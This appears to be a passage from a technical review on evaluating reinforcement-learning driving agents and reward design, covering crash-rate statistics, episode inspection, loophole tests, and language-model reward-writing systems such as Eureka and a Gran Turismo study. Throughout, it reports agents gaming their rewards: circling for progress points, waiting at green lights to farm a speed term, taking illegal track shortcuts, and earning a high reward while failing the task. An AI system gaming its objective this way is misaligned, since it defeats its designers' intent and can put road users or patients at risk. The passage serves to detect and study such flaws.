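*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* similarly compares its simple reward, which has three terms (goals, collisions and leaving the road), with its complex one. Both policies learned by self-play for 100 billion steps, counted across all vehicles. The researchers tested checkpoints from throughout training on 1,000 scenes they had selected for dense interaction, and plotted the at-fault collision rate.

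Each checkpoint drove in traffic where the other vehicles ran a self-play policy and in traffic where they followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead. With the simple reward, collisions in self-play traffic were close to zero at every checkpoint. In IDM traffic, they were about ten times as frequent and did not fall steadily with more training. The complex reward showed the same pattern, with a larger gap between the two kinds of traffic.

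A self-play reward curve could not have revealed this problem because it comes from self-play traffic, and a collision curve from the same traffic would not have helped either. It helped to test the checkpoints among drivers they had not trained with.

This comparison doesn't settle whether rewards should have few terms, because the complex reward also had six times the collision weight. Simple rewards also differ widely in design. On the reactive nuPlan scenes, a self-play policy with the three-term reward scored 67.2, against 90.6 for *CaRL*. The self-play policy scored 92 out of 100 for progress but only 39 for comfort, which its reward left out. *CaRL* includes comfort among its penalty factors. However, *CaRL*'s own tests use the simulators it trained in and allow training in the same towns, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar roads or drivers.

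### Rare crashes on a logarithmic scale

As a policy improves, its average return becomes less useful for judging its safety. The table shows policies in the invented task that crash halfway through some drives and complete the rest cleanly.

| Drives with a crash | Average return | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.50 | 2.25 km |
| 2% | 44.15 | 25 km |
| 0.2% | 44.92 | 250 km |
| 0.02% | 44.99 | 2,500 km |

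Going from 2 to 0.2 per cent makes the vehicle ten times safer but raises the return by only 0.77. On an axis from −20 to 45, that is about 1 per cent of the height. With 100 episodes per point on the curve, the difference would have to exceed about 1.2 to be statistically significant, so this improvement would not be distinguishable from noise.

Plotting the crash rate on a logarithmic axis solves the first problem. Each tenfold reduction takes the same height, so a drop from 2 to 0.2 per cent looks as large as one from 20 to 2 per cent. The noise remains, and the developer needs enough drives to observe some crashes.

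Cornelisse and colleagues plot their reward curve, which approaches its maximum of 1, beside the rates of reached goals, collisions and leaving the road. Close-ups with logarithmic axes show that these rates were still improving slowly in the last four hours of a 24-hour run.

Their test results also show how averages over vehicles can hide failures. The average collision rate was 0.44 per cent and the off-road rate 0.31 per cent, but about 9 per cent of the 10,000 test scenes contained at least one failure, counting vehicles that missed their goals. The rate per scene is higher because a scene can have dozens of vehicles. If 20 vehicles each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5 per cent. The rate per scene is the relevant one for someone who needs whole scenes without errors.

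### When no drive fails

A logarithmic axis has no zero, and a policy with no observed crashes still has an unknown crash rate. The developer can plot an upper bound instead. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent drives without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e* to the power of −*np*, so

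*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 drives without a crash, the crash rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing that it is at most 0.2 per cent takes 1,500 drives without a crash. A policy needs a true rate well below 0.2 per cent to have a good chance of passing, because one with a rate of exactly 0.2 per cent would get through 1,500 drives without a crash only one time in twenty. If one of *n* drives ends in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

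The same formula explains why road testing can't establish very low rates. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) puts the human rate at roughly one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. Showing that an automated vehicle is no worse would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

The rule requires independent drives. If a policy always takes its most probable action and the traffic is also fixed, 1,000 runs of the same scene count as only one drive. Vehicles in the same scene aren't independent either, since one blocked junction can affect all of them.

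The developer also has to choose the checkpoint before seeing the results. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true crash rate of 1 per cent, and each completes 100 test drives. Each has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of finishing without a crash, so about seven will have no crashes. Picking one of those and reporting a bound of 3 per cent would understate the uncertainty. As with the best return, the developer can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new drives.

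### Choosing which episodes to watch

Driving measures count only events that the developer thought of in advance. Watching episodes can reveal other events, but nobody can watch thousands of drives, so it matters which episodes are watched.

The computer should first draw a random sample, before anyone has seen the drives, to show ordinary behaviour. Twenty random drives have an 88 per cent chance of including a habit that occurs in one drive in ten, but only an 18 per cent chance of including one that occurs in one drive in a hundred, so finding rarer behaviour requires sorting the drives.

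The drives with the highest returns are the best place to look for exploitation of the reward. In the invented task, progress is worth at most 50, so a return above 50 is impossible if the reward works as intended. The earlier example of a vehicle that circled for extra progress had a return of 55.9 and would rank first if the drives were sorted by return.

Listing the worst drives separately for each kind of failure reveals more than listing only the drives with the lowest returns, though those show failures too. Cornelisse and colleagues separately examined the worst 0.5 per cent of test scenes for collisions, leaving the road and missed goals. Vehicles left the road most often on unusual layouts such as roundabouts, tight corners and car parks. They collided at junctions, on fast highways and in crowds. Among the scenes with any failure, collision and off-road rates were almost uncorrelated,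 so a list sorted by one would have missed many of the worst cases of the other.

The inspection also showed that the time limit contributed to some collisions, a cause that would not be apparent from the rates alone. Some vehicles had only 9.1 seconds to reach distant goals and collided while trying to squeeze past others.

Where the curve bends, the developer should watch checkpoints from before and after the bend, using the same starting situations and the same random numbers for the traffic. Otherwise, the clips may differ because one vehicle happened to meet a lorry. Early checkpoints can also explain later behaviour. In *CaRL*, a policy trained on the Roach reward had learned to wait at green lights after about two million steps. In many runs, the policy later stopped doing this, but one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up again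 after passing it. Someone who watched only the final policy might mistake this slowing for caution.

Episodes in which a reward term and a driving measure disagree are worth watching even when the return is ordinary. The measure may count an event that the term misses, as when vehicles drove around the red stop line. A penalty without a counted event may point to a faulty sensor or a badly drawn map. For quantities without clear events, such as comfort, the developer can rank the episodes by each and watch those whose ranks differ most.

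### Reward terms beside the video

A viewer can watch a video of an episode beside a plot of each reward term over time, with a marker moving along the plot as the video plays. The viewer can then see which term changed when the vehicle braked, swerved or stopped.

Each reward term needs its own axis. In the invented task, a collision subtracts 20 points in one step, which is 200 times the progress reward for a step at 10 m/s. On a shared axis, the crash would appear as a single spike and the other three terms as flat lines. Running totals make small per-step rewards easier to see, because a steady gain of 0.05 becomes a visible slope.

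The green-light behaviour shows why the combination is useful. On video, the vehicle seems stuck. The plot of the speed term would show that it earns reward by waiting, because the Roach reward treats zero as the ideal speed at a red light and gives the full speed reward for every step the vehicle waits there. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones, so a vehicle that waits through a green light soon earns this reward again, with no risk of a collision.

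### The loophole test

A term can reward bad behaviour that doesn't raise the return, since the vehicle may lose more elsewhere. To test directly whether the behaviour raises the return, Knox and colleagues propose that the developer take a recorded drive with the unwanted behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and calculate the return for both versions. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

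For example, suppose the designers of the invented task add 0.05 for each step at the ideal speed, which is 10 m/s on an open road and zero at a red light. A vehicle reaches a light with five seconds of green left. It stops, waits through those five seconds and 30 seconds of red, and drives on at the next green. In the modified drive, it passes the light without stopping. Ignoring the time for braking and accelerating, the returns are:

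| Reward term | Waits at green | Drives through | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| Time | −8.5 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Ideal speed | +40 | +25 | +15 |
| Total | +81.5 | +70 | +11.5 |

The worse drive earns 11.5 points more, and the breakdown shows which term is responsible. Without the speed term, waiting would lower the return by 3.5. If the modified drive had scored higher, the reward would already favour the better behaviour, and the problem would probably be that the agent had not learned it.

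Comparing two single drives can give the wrong answer when the behaviour involves risk. In the earlier gap example, a vehicle that takes the first gap and gets through returns 45, and one that waits ten seconds returns 44, which would suggest a loophole. But if taking the first gap carries a 3 per cent risk of a crash, its average return is only 45 − 0.03 × 42.5 = 43.7, so waiting earns more on average.

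For risky behaviour, the developer should return the simulator to the moment before the decision and run each choice many times. In this example the choices differ by 0.275 points, and confirming that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 2,700 replays of the risky choice. The replays also include the other vehicles' responses, which a calculation on paper leaves out.

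### Sorting failures and changing the scene

Sisask and colleagues set a good example for inspections by counting what they saw. Of the 117 stop-sign violations that they sorted by cause, as described earlier, only about 16 created danger, which the total alone would not show.

They did the same with 56 failures in Waymax:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the policy's vehicle | 20% |
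| The policy drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| The rear of the vehicle hit the edge as it turned away too sharply | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or from the side braked, and the policy hit it | 14% |
| The policy left too little room when passing | 13% |
| The policy moved into another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

The first group comes from how the simulator places vehicles, so about a fifth of these failures reveal little about the driving. Two other groups, which together make up 32 per cent of the failures, involve the road edge. This suggests a specific weakness that a collision or off-road rate would not identify.

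To test whether a vehicle obeys a rule or merely happens to comply, which sorting recorded failures can't show, Sisask and colleagues built scenes and changed one thing at a time. In 63 of them, a vehicle on a main road and another behind a stop line on a side road were heading for the same junction or roundabout and would have collided at constant speed. No collisions occurred, so the vehicles would have scored perfectly on any safety measure. But the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes and the one behind the stop line in 41 per cent. With 63 scenes, that split is compatible with both vehicles being equally likely to give way.

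The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the scenes again. The vehicle that gave way changed in only one of the 63 scenes, where the vehicle behind the hidden line yielded instead of going first as it had before. The policy apparently uses position and speed, not stop lines, to determine which vehicle yields. A video of a vehicle stopping at a stop line would have suggested that the policy was responding to the line.

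The crosswalk test used 64 scenes in two versions. When a pedestrian stood waiting at the side, the policy stopped in 39 per cent of cases. When the same pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the policy stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14 per cent of cases, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15 per cent and passed behind them in 71 per cent.

Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85 per cent. Counting only stopping would give 14 per cent for the same drives. Real pedestrians might hesitate or turn back when a car approaches, but those in the test never do, so passing behind them may be riskier than it looks in the test.

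A fourth test shows why someone should watch drives that pass. In 128 scenes where a vehicle had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it turned from the wrong lane only once. By the rule above, the true failure rate could still be about 4.7/128, or 3.7 per cent. The replays also showed that the policy usually changed lanes early and gradually before right turns, but only one to three seconds before left turns.

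These inspections require judgement about whether a vehicle "created danger", and the rule-following tests cover only one of the two networks. But another team could check a particular number by building the same kinds of scenes and counting the same outcomes.

### What hand-picked videos leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from videos a developer has chosen for a presentation, because even a policy that crashes on 20 per cent of its drives produces about 80 clean clips in every 100. Such videos can document a loophole by showing that a behaviour is possible, but they cannot show that it is typical. Comparing one policy's best clip with another's average clip is equally uninformative.

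An edited video can also hide whether a policy can drive for a long time without a mistake. *Think2Drive* reports a driving score of 56.8 on what it calls the official CARLA test routes. *CaRL* notes that the accompanying video cuts after every hazard, so it doesn't show the policy handling several in a row.

The *CaRL* researchers estimated what the score should have been on CARLA's long validation routes, which have about 90 hazards each. Think2Drive's own results imply that it handles 84 per cent of hazards. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, a typical penalty, one hazard multiplies the expected score by

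0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944.

After 90 hazards, the expected score is 100 × 0.944⁹⁰, or about 0.6. The simulation in *CaRL* gives the same figure, with an average of 14 infractions per route. *CaRL* concludes that the reported 56.8 probably did not come from the unmodified routes. The estimate treats the hazards as independent and assumes that the vehicle completes every route. The Think2Drive code is not public, so outsiders cannot check which routes the team used.

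## Changing the reward in response to the curves

When the curves or the recorded drives reveal a problem, developers usually change a weight or term in the reward, train again, and check the new curves, repeating this until the agent drives acceptably. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. Eight of the teams whose papers they surveyed described their design process to the researchers, and all eight had worked this way, starting with a weighted sum and changing its weights or terms by hand.

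The habit is also common outside driving. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Booth and colleagues of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners, in which 92 per cent reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89 per cent said their rewards were suboptimal.

### The case against

Knox and colleagues object on principle to changing the reward because of an algorithm's poor performance. They argue that the reward defines the problem and the learning algorithm is one attempt at solving it, so developers who change the reward for this reason are redefining the task to suit the algorithm.

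Knox and colleagues also have a practical objection, which is that the reward can overfit because its developers only see how it works with one algorithm, in one set of scenes and after one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and nobody has checked how agents behave under the reward after that longer training.

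The invented task shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that after a short run the agent faces the same choice as before. It can follow slow traffic safely for a return of 40, or drive at 10 m/s and crash halfway on 10 per cent of drives, for an average return of 40.75. It drives fast, so the developer raises the crash penalty from 20 to 30. Fast driving now averages 39.75, so the agent slows down and the crashes stop.

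The developer keeps the penalty of 30 and starts a much longer run. The agent still tries fast driving now and then and gets better at it, until it would crash on only 5 per cent of fast drives. Fast drives now earn an average reward of 42.4, so the agent speeds up again, and the crash rate rises from zero to 5 per cent. The penalty deterred fast driving only at the skill level the agent had reached in the short run.

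Tuning also distorts comparisons between algorithms. If developers adjust a reward until PPO drives well and then use it to compare PPO with SAC, PPO has an unfair advantage.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of trial-and-error reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) offers some evidence, though from simulated robots rather than vehicles. It compares methods in which a language model repeatedly writes a reward, trains an agent with it and revises it. The comparison uses the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward supplied with the task. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. Across 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, the distance shrank significantly over five rounds in one combination and grew significantly in ten.

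The researchers conclude that the search improves the trained policy without recovering the reference reward. One would expect this if the cycle mainly finds rewards that the algorithm learns well from. But it doesn't prove that the rewards it finds define the task worse than the reference rewards do, because the reference rewards also contain shaping terms.

### The case for

Designers often discover what they want only after seeing an agent behave badly. For example, few would think to penalise a detour around a red stop line before a vehicle had made one. Ma and colleagues, whose work on the racing game Gran Turismo is described below, argue that the same is true of goals stated in words, because language is vague and people refine their idea of a good agent by watching agents.

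*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason why the first version of a reward is so often wrong. Designers make sure that the reward works in the training situations they have in mind. The reward is therefore evidence of what they want in those situations, but it may lead to bad behaviour in others. On this view, a crash in an unforeseen situation gives the designers new information that they would be wrong to ignore.

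*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) deliberately looks for such situations by choosing test environments that should help the designer correct the reward. This worked better than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. In one revealing scene, the automated vehicle crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles. However, the experiment simulated the designer, so it doesn't show how well real people would use the method.

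The objection of principle also has an answer, because Ma, Liang and colleagues separate the reward from a fitness function, which scores the finished policy on what the designer cares about. The fitness function defines the task and stays fixed, while the reward is only a means of training and can change freely. They even treat the dependence on the algorithm as a reason to read the curves, because if the same reward can succeed with one algorithm and fail with another, the designer needs to know how well the algorithm in use is optimising each term.

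This seems right where a good fitness function exists, but there is no agreed one for driving. The answer also does not resolve the practical objection, because a reward tuned to a short run can still fail in a long one.

### Two acceptable kinds of change

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Developers may tune shaping terms if they define them separately, because shaping is part of how the agent learns and not part of the task. They may also change the reward itself when watching the agent has changed their understanding of what makes a good drive, but only to match that new understanding.

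Suppose the developers of the invented task see crashes and raise the collision penalty. Whether this is acceptable depends on why they do it and how they choose the new number:

- They had picked 20 without much thought. Seeing the crashes, they work out that 20 points equal 200 metres of progress and agree that a crash should outweigh at least two kilometres. They set the penalty to 200. This corrects the task definition, so it is acceptable.
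- They still think 20 is right, but the agent is slow to learn to brake. They add a temporary extra penalty, log it as a shaping term, fade it out and judge the agent by its return without it. This is also acceptable.
- They try 30, 40 and 60, find that crashes become rare at 60, and keep it. This is the practice that Knox and colleagues criticise, because the number depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

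One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the developers would still want the new penalty if a better algorithm had prevented the crashes. They would in the first case, because a penalty of 200 matches how bad a crash is, but in the other two they would have no reason to raise the penalty.

The distinction is sound but hard to apply after the change has been made, because the edit to the code may be the same in all three cases. A developer who has tried several values can also easily find a justification for the one that worked. Few penalties will clearly belong to the first case. As the earlier calculation showed, a penalty strict enough for real roads would be in the millions and could stop the agent from learning to drive. Developers who choose a smaller penalty to avoid this are adjusting the reward to help the agent learn, and by Knox and colleagues' standard they should say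 so.

### Language models that read the curves

Eureka automates most of the cycle for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy with each reward and keeps the reward whose policy has the highest fitness. GPT-4 then receives that reward and a report on its training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds.

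Ma, Liang and colleagues call the report "reward reflection". It lists the value of every reward term at regular points in training, along with the success rate and episode length. The fitness score shows whether a reward worked, and the terms are meant to show why. When the team left only the fitness score in the report, the average result on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

The instructions to GPT-4 include rules for reading the values. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 must rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes during training, the algorithm supposedly cannot optimise it, and GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. If a term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 must rescale it.

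For driving, the last two rules are risky. Discarding a collision term because it stays at zero could bring the crashes back. On a clean drive in the invented task, progress is worth +50 and time −5. Dividing the progress weight by ten would make the two terms equally large, but a collision would then outweigh 2,000 metres of progress instead of 200. The sizes of the curves don't show whether that would be an improvement.

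Later evidence for per-term feedback is weaker. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 features of such systems on nine robot tasks. Only four clearly helped, and these included summarising the feedback but not giving feedback on individual terms. The effects varied widely between tasks, so this doesn't show that the terms are useless. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds a separate diagnosis step that gives the language model a description of how the policy failed before the model rewrites the reward.

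Several driving systems use the same cycle. *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a language model the current reward code and the training results and asks for an improved version. *LearningFlow* (2025) does this for urban driving, using one language-model agent to analyse the task and another to write the reward for the next phase of training.

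When a language model revises the reward, it can shift a problem from one term to another, as people can. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5.2 revised the steering controller's reward using summaries of drives through bends in CARLA. The first revision improved some steering measures but reduced overall progress, so the reward needed further changes to its scale and penalties.

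### The Gran Turismo study

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* gives the most detailed account of such a system for vehicles, though on a race track. Michel Ma and colleagues (Eureka was led by a different Ma, Yecheng Jason Ma) wanted to do without a fitness function. They gave the system a goal in words: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They used GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, for comparison. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long time.

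In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the system's earlier judgements of which agents drove better. The system then trains one agent with each of these five for 300 epochs of 6,000 training steps.

The system chooses among the five agents by comparing them in pairs. A model that can process video receives up to three minutes of footage of both agents, cut into 15-second clips, along with data recorded from the game. It describes the differences, and a language model uses the descriptions to pick the better agent. A statistical model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking. The system does not use the reward curves to choose, so it does not matter that returns under different rewards are not comparable.

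The language model then receives the winner's reward code, the instructions from earlier rounds and the total of each reward term, multiplied by its weight. It also receives written feedback from a person who has watched the agent. It can change a term's weight or rewrite, remove or add terms, and its instructions warn against making too many significant changes at once.

The curves in this report are very coarse. The system records the totals every 100 epochs, so a run of 300 epochs gives only a few points, each from a single race. In the invented task, if a policy crashed halfway on 20 per cent of its drives, the total would fall from 45 to 2.5 between two points 16 per cent of the time, even if the policy had not changed.

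After the last round, Ma and colleagues trained new agents with the final reward for 1,500 epochs, five times as long as in the search. Each agent then drove 100 four-lap races from last place against 19 cars controlled by the game. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran the whole search ten times, and did the same for two variants:

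| | Full system | One reward per round | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance was 318 metres, and a human expert's was 549 metres. The best of the new agents beat GT Sophy with 243 metres, but that is the best result of ten runs, and seven of the ten did not achieve a better average place. The validity rule favours GT Sophy, which passes it by definition. All races used one car on one track.

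The filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues found that it needs about 100 earlier judgements to do comfortably better than chance, and a search produced at most 40.

Human feedback made the largest difference. In the third variant, a language model's description of the agent replaced the person's comments, and the rewards tended to get worse from round to round. Most of these agents probably failed because they exceeded the limits on contact and on leaving the course. A gap as large as 10 valid agents against 3 would rarely occur by chance.

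### The terms it produced

The language model mostly used the same kinds of terms as the human experts. The table compares GT Sophy's eight terms with the categories that Ma and colleagues found in 200 generated rewards.

| GT Sophy's terms | Similar terms in generated rewards | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the track | Forward progress | 100% |
| Time with a tyre off course | Leaving the track | 100% |
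| Collision with a car when at fault; any collision with a car | Avoiding collisions | 100% |
| Hitting a wall | No separate category | – |
| Large steering changes; frequent changes of steering direction | Smooth driving | 91% |
| Gaining or losing places | Clean overtaking | 59% |
| | Better position in the race | 58.5% |
| None | Staying near the centre line | 55% |
| None | Crossing the finish line | 15.5% |
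| None | Closing the gap to the next car | 8.5% |
| None | Penalty for overtaking off the track | 3.5% |

More than half of the generated rewards include a term for staying near the centre line. Shaping of this kind kept Jaritz and colleagues' rally car off the best line through bends. GT Sophy's reward includes progress measured along the centre line but no term for staying near it.

The generated rewards differed mainly in their weights. Ma and colleagues could make almost any of them correlate nearly perfectly with the best one by changing only the weights. They reweighted the final rewards of two poor runs in this way and trained new agents with them. One agent improved. The other placed better but collided more, so even a near-perfect correlation between two rewards did not guarantee similar driving.

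### What a loop that sees only curves would miss

None of these studies tests a driving system that reads only reward curves. Eureka also uses the fitness score, and the Gran Turismo variant without human feedback still uses video and game data. But their results indicate what such a system would miss.

It would miss faults that no reward term measures. Some of the racing agents took illegal shortcuts, and Ma and colleagues had to add the time spent off course to their evaluation to detect them. The curves for a reward without a term for leaving the track would have shown only faster progress and better race positions.

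A system given only the reward terms would also keep some rewards that it should reject. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, examined Eureka's rewards on 20 robot-hand tasks. With 10.4 per cent of those rewards, the agent collected a high reward while failing the task. Eureka can discard them because it is also given the success rate. Without that rate, a system might rank them among its best.

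Even a good fitness score shows little about how the agent achieved it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well, though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On the study's humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least three-quarters of the reference reward, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural. Both raters co-wrote the paper, but the examples include robots that flail instead of walking.

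A curve can also fall when the behaviour gets better. Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced the automatic report on a running humanoid with feedback written by a person. The resulting agent ran a bit more slowly than Eureka's best one, so it would have scored worse on speed alone, but its gait was more stable and a large majority of 20 people who watched both preferred it.

Even with video, a viewer can't see quantities such as contact force. In the Gran Turismo study, the model's judgements of agents matched those of human experts 63 per cent of the time when it was given only video, 71 per cent with only the game data, and 74 per cent with both. The experts agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time.

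### A record for each change

Developers can guard against fitting the reward to the learner by writing down each change before they train with it. The record needs to include the reward version, the reason for the change, the predicted effect on each per-term curve, and a driving measure that nobody uses for tuning.

The record of each reward version should include the termination rule, discount factor, step length, algorithm and length of training. Knox and colleagues suggest that writing out the full problem can reveal mistakes. Keeping old versions also lets developers undo a change. *MLREF* (2026), a system for robot control, tests how much each part of the reward contributes and automatically goes back to an earlier version when a revision fails.

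The reason should state whether the change corrects the task definition or helps the agent learn. For the invented task, it might read: "A crash should outweigh two kilometres of progress. We had set it at 200 metres." The new penalty is 200, and the current policy drives at 10 m/s and crashes halfway through 10 per cent of its drives. The predictions could then be:

| Reward term | Current policy, old penalty | Current policy, new penalty | Prediction after retraining |
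|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +47.5 | +47.5 | +49.5 or more |
| Collisions | −2.0 | −20.0 | −4 or closer to zero |
| Time | −4.75 | −4.75 | No worse than −6 |
| Harsh acceleration | 0 | 0 | No worse than −0.5 |
| Return | +40.75 | +22.75 | +39 or more |

The prediction for collisions means a crash rate of at most 2 per cent. Suppose the agent instead learns to follow slow traffic at 5 m/s. Its return is 40 and it never crashes, so the total and the collision term both match the prediction. But the time term is −10, which shows that the agent avoids crashes in a way the developers did not expect. They can then decide whether to accept slower drives, instead of discovering the change later.

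The measure left out of tuning might be near misses per kilometre, counted in scenes the developers have not used before. If crashes become rarer but near misses don't, the agent may only have learned to avoid contact by a narrow margin. Once the developers change the reward because of this measure, it is no longer independent, and they need another measure or new scenes.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies the same principle to its own two methods. Its researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks, then compared the resulting methods with earlier ones on 21 tasks. The new methods still ranked first and second when the researchers left out all seven tasks used at any point in development. The researchers also reported how many configurations they had tried. A developer's record should likewise include the rewards that failed, because the best of 24 attempts will look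 better than it is, as does the best of several checkpoints.
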